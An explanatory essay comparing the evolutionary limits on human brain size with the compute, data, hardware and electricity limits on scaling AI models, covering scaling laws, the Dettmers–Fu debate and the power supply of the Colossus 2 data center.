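# Do Artificial Neural Networks Face Limits Like Those on Brain Size?

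## How brains are limited in size, and what a neural network is made of

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its design borrows loosely from the brain, where nerve cells (neurons) influence one another through junctions called synapses. These networks run today's chatbots and coding agents, and developers have improved them in large part by making them bigger.

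*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) describes how human brains tripled in size over about 2.5 million years, starting from roughly the size of a modern chimpanzee's brain. Biologists have offered several reasons why such growth can't go on forever: a larger brain needs more food, has to fit through the birth canal, takes years to mature, gives off more heat, and takes longer for signals to cross. Some writers on AI infer that machines, which have no skull or womb, can grow into far larger and more capable minds than ours. Others reply that computation is also physical and has its own limits.

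### What held the human brain to its size

An adult brain has a volume of about 1,350 cm³, according to figures in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. It runs on roughly 20 watts, which *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* equates to about 400 kilocalories a day. Other estimates range from 12 watts, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, to 25. This is very little power for a computer, but it is a large share of the body's energy use. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but burns 20 percent of the calories a person uses at rest.

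The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The same calculation for a later study of five elderly women gives 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group did the later study, still defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

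The number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain by a factor of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, which *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, lists about 3.1 × 10¹¹ synapses per cubic centimeter of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Hofman puts the cortex's gray matter at about half the brain's volume. By this rough calculation, the cortex alone should hold about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is within Carlsmith's range.

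Anthropologists disagree about what kept this organ from growing further, and about the weight of every candidate.

Food is the most obvious limit on brain size. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so a human ancestor with more neurons had to find more food or have a smaller body. How severe this trade-off was depends on diet. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that a leading model of the trade-off takes its feeding rates from ten mostly plant-eating primates and leaves out the meat and fat that early humans may have added.

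Birth may also limit brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a pelvis built for walking upright leaves little room. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, found that the human fit is the tightest among living apes, but that squirrel monkeys and bushbabies have tighter ones. According to *Take it to the limit*, it is still unclear whether the pelvis or the mother's metabolism explains why human babies are born so undeveloped.

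Human babies are born undeveloped, with at most 30 percent of adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 percent in the great apes, according to *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. The rest has to grow during a long childhood, while the family provides for the child. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at about 87 percent in a newborn and 44 percent at age five, though Scientific American gives 65 percent for newborns. Hofman adds that larger brains go with later maturity and slower reproduction, so each generation takes longer to replace itself.

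Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, which the blood carries off. Some researchers think that better cooling by the veins of the head allowed the human brain to expand. Hofman doubts that heat or food supply alone would keep the human brain from reaching ten times its present size, and he also thinks the size of the pelvis is an unlikely limit.

Hofman does take signal delay seriously as a limit. In a larger brain, messages have farther to travel, and the nerve fibers that carry them fill a growing share of the volume. In his model, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present human size, and declines beyond that. He extrapolates from monkeys, apes and humans and assumes that the layout of the brain stays the same. Today's human brain is well below that peak, so even if Hofman is right, we still don't know why it stopped growing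 where it did. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist interviewed by Scientific American, doubts that a hard limit exists and expects diminishing returns instead.

### Parameters, tokens and chips

An artificial "neuron" is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters.

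Training sets a network's parameters automatically. Agoston (2024) explains in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* that a network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until the output agrees with the correct answer. A language model is trained on text, cut into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each. The network predicts a missing or upcoming token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

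Both jobs run on accelerators, chips designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. The parameters are stored beside the processor in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the chip has to fetch them before it can use them. The speed of a model therefore often depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, as well as on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Fetching also uses far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures showing that retrieving two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A large model also needs more than one chip, and the links that carry data between the chips are called the interconnect.

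### What a model costs to train and to run

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed.) Two approximations cover most of what follows:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

$$\text{inference FLOP per token} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters}$$

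The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter performs for every token. Training runs the same forward calculation, then works backward through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, adding 4 to the original 2 to make 6. Both formulas leave out some smaller calculations, which grow when the model handles very long texts. "Active" parameters are the ones that a given token uses. A conventional network uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time.

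*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that one model in Meta's Llama 3 family, from 2024, has 70 billion parameters, and gives up to 15 trillion training tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One V100, an older accelerator that Carlsmith rates at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need 2,000 years at full speed, which is why developers spread training over thousands of chips. Inference takes far less computation, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The same V100 could do the arithmetic for a 300-word answer in roughly half a second, ignoring memory access time.

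How should a developer divide a training budget between a larger network and more text? The tool for this is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training computation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) examines the best-known one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite text. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. Both shrink slowly; if α were one third, halving the second term would take eight times as many parameters. Enlarging the network does not reduce the third term, so a huge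 network trained on too little text still has the error caused by that shortage.

An earlier rule held that a developer with ten times as much computation available should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that model size and the number of tokens should grow in proportion, so that ten times as much computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. In the original study, this compute-optimal rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. For example, *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) gives 205 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters.

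The 2022 study also tested the rule directly. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, training it took the same amount of compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests, and better than a model with 530 billion parameters too, which suggests that capability doesn't depend on size alone.

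The rule minimizes error for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Llama 3's 70 billion parameters would call for about 1.4 trillion tokens under the rule. Meta used about ten times that, because a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run. Performance was still improving at 15 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the text, and preliminary results in *More Compute Is What You Need* suggest that total computation matters much more than how a developer divides it between network size and training data.

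### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Many comparisons between brains and models treat a parameter as equivalent to a synapse. Both determine how strongly one unit affects another, and both change with experience. By that measure, the larger Llama model has between 1/1,400 and 1/14,000 as many connections as a human brain. This ratio is hard to interpret because parameters and synapses differ in nearly every other respect.

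*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much information a synapse can store. The researchers searched rat brain tissue for places where a single nerve fiber made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Two such synapses share a history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The 17 pairs analyzed were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8 percent, while synapses in general varied by a factor of 60. At that precision, the range allows at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits of information. Developers commonly store a neural network parameter in 16 bits, though fewer often suffice.

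So a synapse may hold less information than a parameter, but it also does more. Its signals are partly random, and Bartol and colleagues calculate that the precision they saw requires averaging over several minutes of activity. It also changes physically. According to *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, small synaptic spines (the knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit) can vanish within days while large ones last for months or years, and it is unclear how the brain keeps long-term memories despite this turnover. A parameter, by contrast, keeps the same value until someone retrains the model.

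Synapses and parameters also work at different rates. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes a range from Carlsmith in which a synapse passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. A parameter in a conventional network does its multiplication for every token.

Estimates of the brain's total storage capacity also vary widely. Hofman cites 1.25 terabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the total is between 59 and 590 terabytes, and Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have needed 10,000 terabytes. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that a need for more than 10²¹ is unlikely. He says explicitly that this is not an "equivalent" of the brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is more skeptical and warns that rating nervous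 systems in FLOP may mismeasure them. Equating parameters with synapses can support little more than order-of-magnitude comparisons.

Power is easier to compare because brains and computers can both be measured in watts. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2023, drew 21 megawatts, about as much as a million brains, and the largest AI data centers now draw far more.

| Figure | Value | Source |
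|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | 61 to 99 billion; usual figure 86 billion | Goriely |
| Synapses in a human brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, as quoted in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* |
| Volume of a human brain | about 1,350 cm³ | *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* |
| Power of a human brain | about 20 watts | *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* |
| Power of the Frontier supercomputer | 21 million watts | *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* |
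| Speed of the Frontier supercomputer | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* |

### Fixed and priced limits

Spending money can raise some limits but not others, and which kind a limit is can depend on how much time is available. Suppose a bakery sells out every morning. The oven is a fixed limit on tomorrow's bread, because no amount of money will put a second one in the kitchen overnight. Over a year it becomes a priced limit, because the baker can buy another oven, then rent the shop next door, then open a branch across town, though each extra hundred loaves may cost more than the last.

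A fixed limit here is one that no available spending or redesign can move within the period under discussion. A resource limit can be moved by using more resources, though the amount needed may rise steeply. Brain size is fixed for a living person, who can't add a liter of brain at any price, but over 2.5 million years it tripled in the human line, which took more food and longer childhoods. The training cost of a larger network also looks like a resource limit. Under the compute-optimal rule, a network with ten times the parameters needs ten times the text and so a hundred times the computation, which a developer can buy as long as the money, chips and text last.

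## The argument that machines escape the brain's limits, and the reply that they do not

Call the inference from the brain's bodily limits to far larger machine minds the escape argument. Its supporters rarely write it out in steps, but the steps would be roughly these:

1. Limits peculiar to living bodies held the human brain to its size.
2. Machines do not share those limits.
3. Larger networks are more capable.
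4. So machines have room to become far more capable than people.

The three premises above do not quite establish the conclusion. Because machines have limits too, the argument also requires that those limits lie well above the brain's and that capability keep rising with size for most of the way to them.

The phrase "peculiar to living bodies" is also ambiguous. Only living bodies have skulls and birth canals, but energy, heat and signal delay constrain any physical computer too, though the numbers may be very different.

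### Who makes the argument

A PsyPost explainer on superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) points out that data centers, unlike brains, don't have to fit through a birth canal. Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) made the same point earlier and at more length. He calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" and attributes it to factors such as slow neurons and the size of skull that a primate can give birth to. AIs could be as big as buildings or cities, he writes: "When we can make circuits no smaller, we can just add more of them." His support for the idea that ability extends far above us is weaker. He observes that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the gap between the idiot and a mouse, but this shows how far the scale extends below humans, not how far it extends above them.

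The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the more careful claim that machines have limits, but that these are a long way off. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, he lists five hardware and five software advantages of digital minds. One of the hardware advantages is the number of computing elements. He says skull volume and metabolism are the most obvious limits on the number of neurons in a brain, and that cooling, development time and signal delay may also matter in larger brains. Computer hardware, by contrast, he describes as "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". For signal delay, he supports this with a calculation of how large a machine could be.

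To link brain size to ability, Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are about three and a half times the size of theirs, and we developed science and technology. But he also mentions that a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours. Whales have developed neither science nor technology, so volume can't be the whole explanation. Bostrom himself writes that small changes in brain volume "and wiring" had large effects.

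In a paper on the advantages of digital minds, Sotala adds that a program can move to better hardware, while a person can't drastically upgrade their brain. Our ancestors' brains did improve drastically, but that took a few million years.

### Yudkowsky on what a bigger brain is worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more thought than the others to whether size helps. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues with the economist Robin Hanson, who had modeled a future economy made of many copies of human-like minds. Yudkowsky thinks the same computing power would be better used to build faster, larger or better-designed minds than to build more of them. Human employers don't have this option, because "we can't just hire a researcher with three times the cranial volume". He guesses that researchers with four times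 the brain size would be worth significantly more than four times as many researchers, though he admits in a footnote that he says this "with considerable handwaving".

His best evidence is indirect and comes from evolution. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little to the animal, or if extra neurons added little thinking, evolution should pocket the saving and the brain should shrink. In our lineage brains got better designed and also grew. So more brain must have been worth paying for, at least over that stretch. (Economists know the pattern from lighting: when lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it overall.)

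Yudkowsky says that we can learn very little from the fossil record about how much more capable a larger brain makes its owner. He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were all it took. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at about 0.3, so it statistically accounts for about 9 percent of the variation, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that.

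He also doubts that the birth canal set the limit on brain size. Difficult births would explain why we never see mutants with triple-sized heads, even if such heads would make them superintelligent. But plenty of people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. This is a problem for the escape argument, because if the birth canal was not the limit, brains may have stopped growing because the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing intelligence from reproductive success. John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, had one child. Selection may have stopped favoring greater intelligence even though larger brains would still have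 produced it.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had mostly dropped the bodily limits from his public case. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, the argument rests on speed, copying and the sharing of experience. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They calculate that even if reproducing one neural signal takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. These reasons support the same conclusion as the escape argument but do not depend on its claims about skulls and pelvises.

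The evidence that size matters is more direct for artificial networks. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram (2025) observes that neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in capability as they have grown, though he calls this only suggestive. The networks that passed those thresholds were usually also trained on more text and with better methods. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size, which shows how much those factors can matter.

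The premise about bodies is disputed. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* grants that evolution or surgeons might solve the birth-canal problem, but argues that physics would soon block further improvement, whether from more neurons or from faster communication between them. If so, the brain's limits come partly from being made of neurons, and a machine made of other materials might escape them, but only if those materials do better.

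### Dettmers draws the opposite conclusion

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In December 2025 he published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do whatever people can.) He later disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of the text from his dictation. The essay compares brains with machines, as Bostrom and Muehlhauser do, and concludes that machines are about to get stuck too.

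Dettmers argues that an animal's diet limits how large a brain it can support, and that cooking raised the human limit by making more calories available. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that if our brains were any bigger, the gut couldn't supply enough nutrients to keep both alive. He says the obstacle is energy, not the width of the birth canal, and he calls present human intelligence a physical boundary that we can't cross.

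He states this much more firmly than the evidence allows. He writes that a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99 percent accuracy, but gives no source. Researchers still dispute the role of the mother's metabolism. Since most of the brain's growth comes after birth, a species could also evolve larger adult brains by growing them more in childhood, although its children would need more food. If Yudkowsky is right about Neanderthal brains, Neanderthal mothers were able to provide enough food for brains slightly larger than ours.

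The argument about machines doesn't depend on the biology, however, and Dettmers knows much more about machines. It has three parts.

The first is about moving data. A computer has to bring information together from different places before it can combine it. Smaller transistors have made the combining very efficient, but moving the data has not improved as much. According to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so fetching something from twice as far away takes four times as much. His example is the cache, the small memory built into a processor. Processors have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology, and the larger levels are slower because they sit farther from the part that does the arithmetic. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second,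 but they couldn't get data to it fast enough to make use of that speed.

Dettmers thinks the software is near a limit too. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates between processing each token by itself and pulling in relevant information from other tokens. He thinks any information processor has to do these two things, and that the transformer is close to the best physically possible way of doing them.

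Dettmers claims that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that designers can add only once. Half of his examples involve storing numbers in fewer bits, which lets a chip handle more of them per second. Designers went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. There isn't much further to go, since a number needs at least one bit, and Dettmers's own research suggests that shrinking the numbers further would mean giving up something else. High-bandwidth memory and special circuits for matrix arithmetic were also one-time gains. He expects the remaining gains, from better engineering of whole racks of chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

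The third part is his rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward takes several times as much as the last. He sees this in physics, where we have learned less and less from increasingly expensive experiments, and in research generally, where most new ideas in a field refine old ones. The scaling law for language models is similar, because each further halving of the error due to limited size requires multiplying the number of parameters again.

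Why should this start to hurt now, if it was always true? Because until recently, Dettmers says, chips improved exponentially as well and canceled it out. Here is an invented example in which every step of progress takes ten times the computation of the one before:

| Step | Computation needed | Cost if chips get ten times cheaper between steps | Cost if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | $1 million | $1 million |
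| 2 | 10 units | $1 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 100 units | $1 million | $100 million |
| 4 | 1,000 units | $1 million | $1 billion |

Dettmers believes the industry has moved from the third column to the fourth, so he expects scaling to have "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

He doesn't deny that larger networks are more capable. He says that he believes in scaling laws and that scaling will improve performance. What he denies is that machines escape the kind of limit that stopped the brain, since in his view both run out of resources and machines are nearly there. Nor does he think a superintelligence could get around this by improving itself, because its improvements would face the same rising costs. (His title also leans on a definition. He counts physical labor as part of AGI, and expects robots to have a limited impact because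 data from the physical world is so expensive to collect. That could be true whatever happened to chips.)

Dettmers's argument does not fully support the forecast. A cost that rises tenfold with each step is a steep economic limit, but when it stops progress depends on how much people are willing to spend. Dettmers attributes the end of progress to physical limits without estimating that amount.

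The essay is also inconsistent about whether there are new ideas left to find. Dettmers says that research on transformers has little left to discover, but he also warns the large labs that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached the frontier with far less hardware, and might build the best model if they "innovate beyond scale". They could do that only if there were something left to find. Yudkowsky would raise this objection, since he expects better algorithms to matter more than hardware. His 2013 paper also contains a reply to the rule about exponential resources. Getting from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to modern humans took a brain about four times as large, not a hundred times. He also sees no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each successive improvement. This counts against the rule as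 a universal law of minds, but less against Dettmers's narrower claim about transformers and GPUs, where engineers can measure the growth in resources needed.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel, Max Tegmark and seven others, parodies the idea that machines can't surpass humans by offering seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The parody works against arguments from principle, but mostly not against Dettmers's, because he names a mechanism and a date that other people can check.

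### Fu's reply, and what idle chips are worth

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes it. Fu accepts that computation has real physical limits but argues that today's systems are nowhere near them. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed for the model's own calculations, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. Developers could also train with 4-bit numbers. He argues that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones came into use.

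The 20 percent figure holds up reasonably well, but it depends on what counts as the chip's peak speed. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's announcement that its largest Llama 4 model reached 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU, using 8-bit numbers. That is about a fifth of what an H100, Nvidia's standard chip at the time, can do with 8-bit numbers. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives about 37 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The two estimates may not conflict, because these chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same run looks half as efficient when measured against the 8-bit peak.

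Raising chip utilization from 20 to 100 percent, which no real training run achieves, would multiply the useful work by five. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training might roughly double it again, for a total gain of about ten, consistent with the next order of magnitude mentioned in Together AI's summary. A factor of ten corresponds to one more row in the table above. That could matter a great deal in practice, but it's another gain that can happen only once, and the following row would require ten times as much again. Fu also mentions larger clusters, but buying more chips is a way to pay the rising cost, not to lower it.

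Much of the disagreement is about why the chips are idle. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which brought the two men together in January, describes Dettmers as stressing the burden of moving data and Fu as stressing better software. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data is consistent with both views. Programmers can remove the wait if it comes from clumsy programs, but they mostly can't if it comes from the distance data must travel.

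Some of the gain in speed comes from the programs. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 439* that Meta used AI to write kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, and got speedups ranging from 1.25 times to 17 times. The largest was for one operation on Meta's own chips. The gain for a whole system is smaller. If an operation takes up a tenth of the running time, making it 17 times faster saves about 9 percent of the total. Even so, a 17-fold speedup means that this operation, at least, had not been running at a physical limit.

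Dettmers and Fu agree more than their titles suggest. Both use AI agents in their own work and recommend them, and Dettmers tells his readers to use agents or be left behind.

### The forecast a year later

Dettmers's window runs from December 2026 to December 2027, so it is only now opening. Some events from before he wrote support him. In February 2025 OpenAI released a very large model and said publicly how hard it had been to train. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that the company deprecated it two months later and shut it down that July. This is evidence more about price than about capability, because a better model may still not be worth what it costs to run.

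Progress has not plateaued since then, and the error of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. This doesn't fully refute Dettmers, because he predicted an end to gains from scale, and some of the improvement may come from better methods. But it makes his view that little remains to improve in the software harder to defend.

Others expect money to limit hardware growth. Nesov expects growth to slow to the pace at which chips improve once a single training system costs around $100 billion, unless reliable AI agents change that. Dettmers reasons similarly but doesn't give a figure.

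Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expects one more jump and then a return to physical limits. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview with him, he estimates the use of GPUs for new discoveries at about 35 percent of the optimum. Fully automating AI research might raise it to 90 percent. He compares the effect of that increase, a factor of about 2.6, to the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's later reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90 to 99 percent would change little, and the labs would be short of chips again.

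In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), says that machines obey the same laws of the universe as everything else and that thinking is often not what slows things down. Making a chip takes three months, and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, however clever the customer is. Yet he expects machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, to be humanity's successors in the long run. He accepts that intelligence can exceed the human level but doubts that this will happen quickly.

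## Energy supply: the body's food budget and the gigawatt data center

A resting human body burns about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and the brain uses about 400 of those. A brain with twice as many neurons would need another 400. The person could eat a fifth more, or the other organs could use a quarter less energy. Either might happen over many generations, if food becomes plentiful or a richer diet lets the gut shrink.

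The owner of a data center can buy more electricity or build a power plant next to the site. Both take time and money.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In late November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated its IT power (the power available to the computers, excluding cooling) at 1,246 megawatts (MW). That made it the largest known AI data center. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was second at 1,037 MW.

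Earlier that month the order was reversed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, listed New Carlisle at the same 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company filings, and about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The two sites differ by less than that, so the ranking could be wrong.

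At 20 watts each, 1,246 MW would run about 62 million brains. This ignores the overhead on both sides. Epoch's usual assumption for an owner like SpaceXAI is that cooling and other equipment add 40 percent at peak, which brings the site to about 1,740 MW. A brain needs a body, and a resting body burns about 100 watts. On that basis the site at full load matches about 17 million resting people. (Real sites average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.)

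SpaceXAI built it quickly. The dates and costs below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, except for the last row, which adds the late-November estimate.

| Date | Months since land clearing began | IT power | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | none | not given |
| October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 15 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
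| November 2026 | 21 | 1,246 MW | not given |

### Turbines, batteries and the grid

Buildings ordinarily get their power from the grid. For a site this size, the utility brings a high-voltage line to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. (High voltage carries the same power with less current, so less power is lost as heat on the way.) The utility also needs enough power plants to supply the new customer and everyone else at once, even on the day of the year when supply is tightest. If it doesn't have enough, the customer has to wait while the utility builds more or buys power elsewhere.

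According to Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on SpaceXAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable gas turbines, which burn gas to spin a generator. It put them in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. Epoch's images show several of them in place but not fully connected in early September 2025, and apparently connected six weeks later. By July 2026 regulators counted 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, more than twice as many turbines as the company had acknowledged.

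The hurry makes financial sense. Gaffney quotes an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a year's delay would cost a 946 MW site roughly $10 billion in revenue.

The law delayed the turbines, or nearly did. Mississippi had allowed portable equipment to run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued, calling the turbines an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. In August the company agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines but planned to replace them with equivalent ones, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026).

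Batteries can make it easier for a data center to get a grid connection. A utility usually runs short of power only at peak times, so a customer that can leave the grid during those hours is much easier to serve. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack batteries in a satellite image from July. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) explains that they could let the campus disconnect for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, asks it to. To replace a full gigawatt for that long, each container would have to deliver about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has published the system's specifications, so it's hard to know whether they can.

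The large grid connection came last. On 29 November 2026, 21 months after land clearing began, Musk announced a 500,000-volt link to TVA that would add almost a gigawatt. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) quotes TVA's public statement of welcome, which mentions the batteries, but adds that the utility has not explained how it will divide the costs among its customers. The figure of almost a gigawatt comes only from Musk. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA has given no figure in megawatts and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

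TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* reports that Musk went further a week later, saying the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2,500 MW, or about 3,500 MW at peak with the usual overhead. All 69 turbines plus a full gigawatt from TVA would supply less than 2,800 MW. Unless SpaceXAI has added a lot of generation since July, it could install the computers by then but couldn't run them all at full load. In August, Epoch projected 1,531 MW by early 2027.

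Other companies are bringing their own generators. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts (GW) of gas plants that developers plan to build to power their own data centers. Many may never be built, but the total suggests that developers expect delays in getting power from the grid.

### Seven more years of doubling

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An obvious ceiling on this growth is all the electricity in the United States. *Power & grid demand*, a page of live grid data, lists 89.3 GW for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, and gives this as 21 percent of the national total. That puts the total at about 425 GW.

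$$\frac{425\ \text{GW}}{1.246\ \text{GW}} \approx 341 \approx 2^{8.4}$$

$$8.4\ \text{doublings} \times 10\ \text{months} = 84\ \text{months} = 7\ \text{years}$$

One site would use all the electricity in the country by late 2033. The 425 GW figure is a reading at one moment, not an average over the year, but an average of 500 GW would move the date by only about two months.

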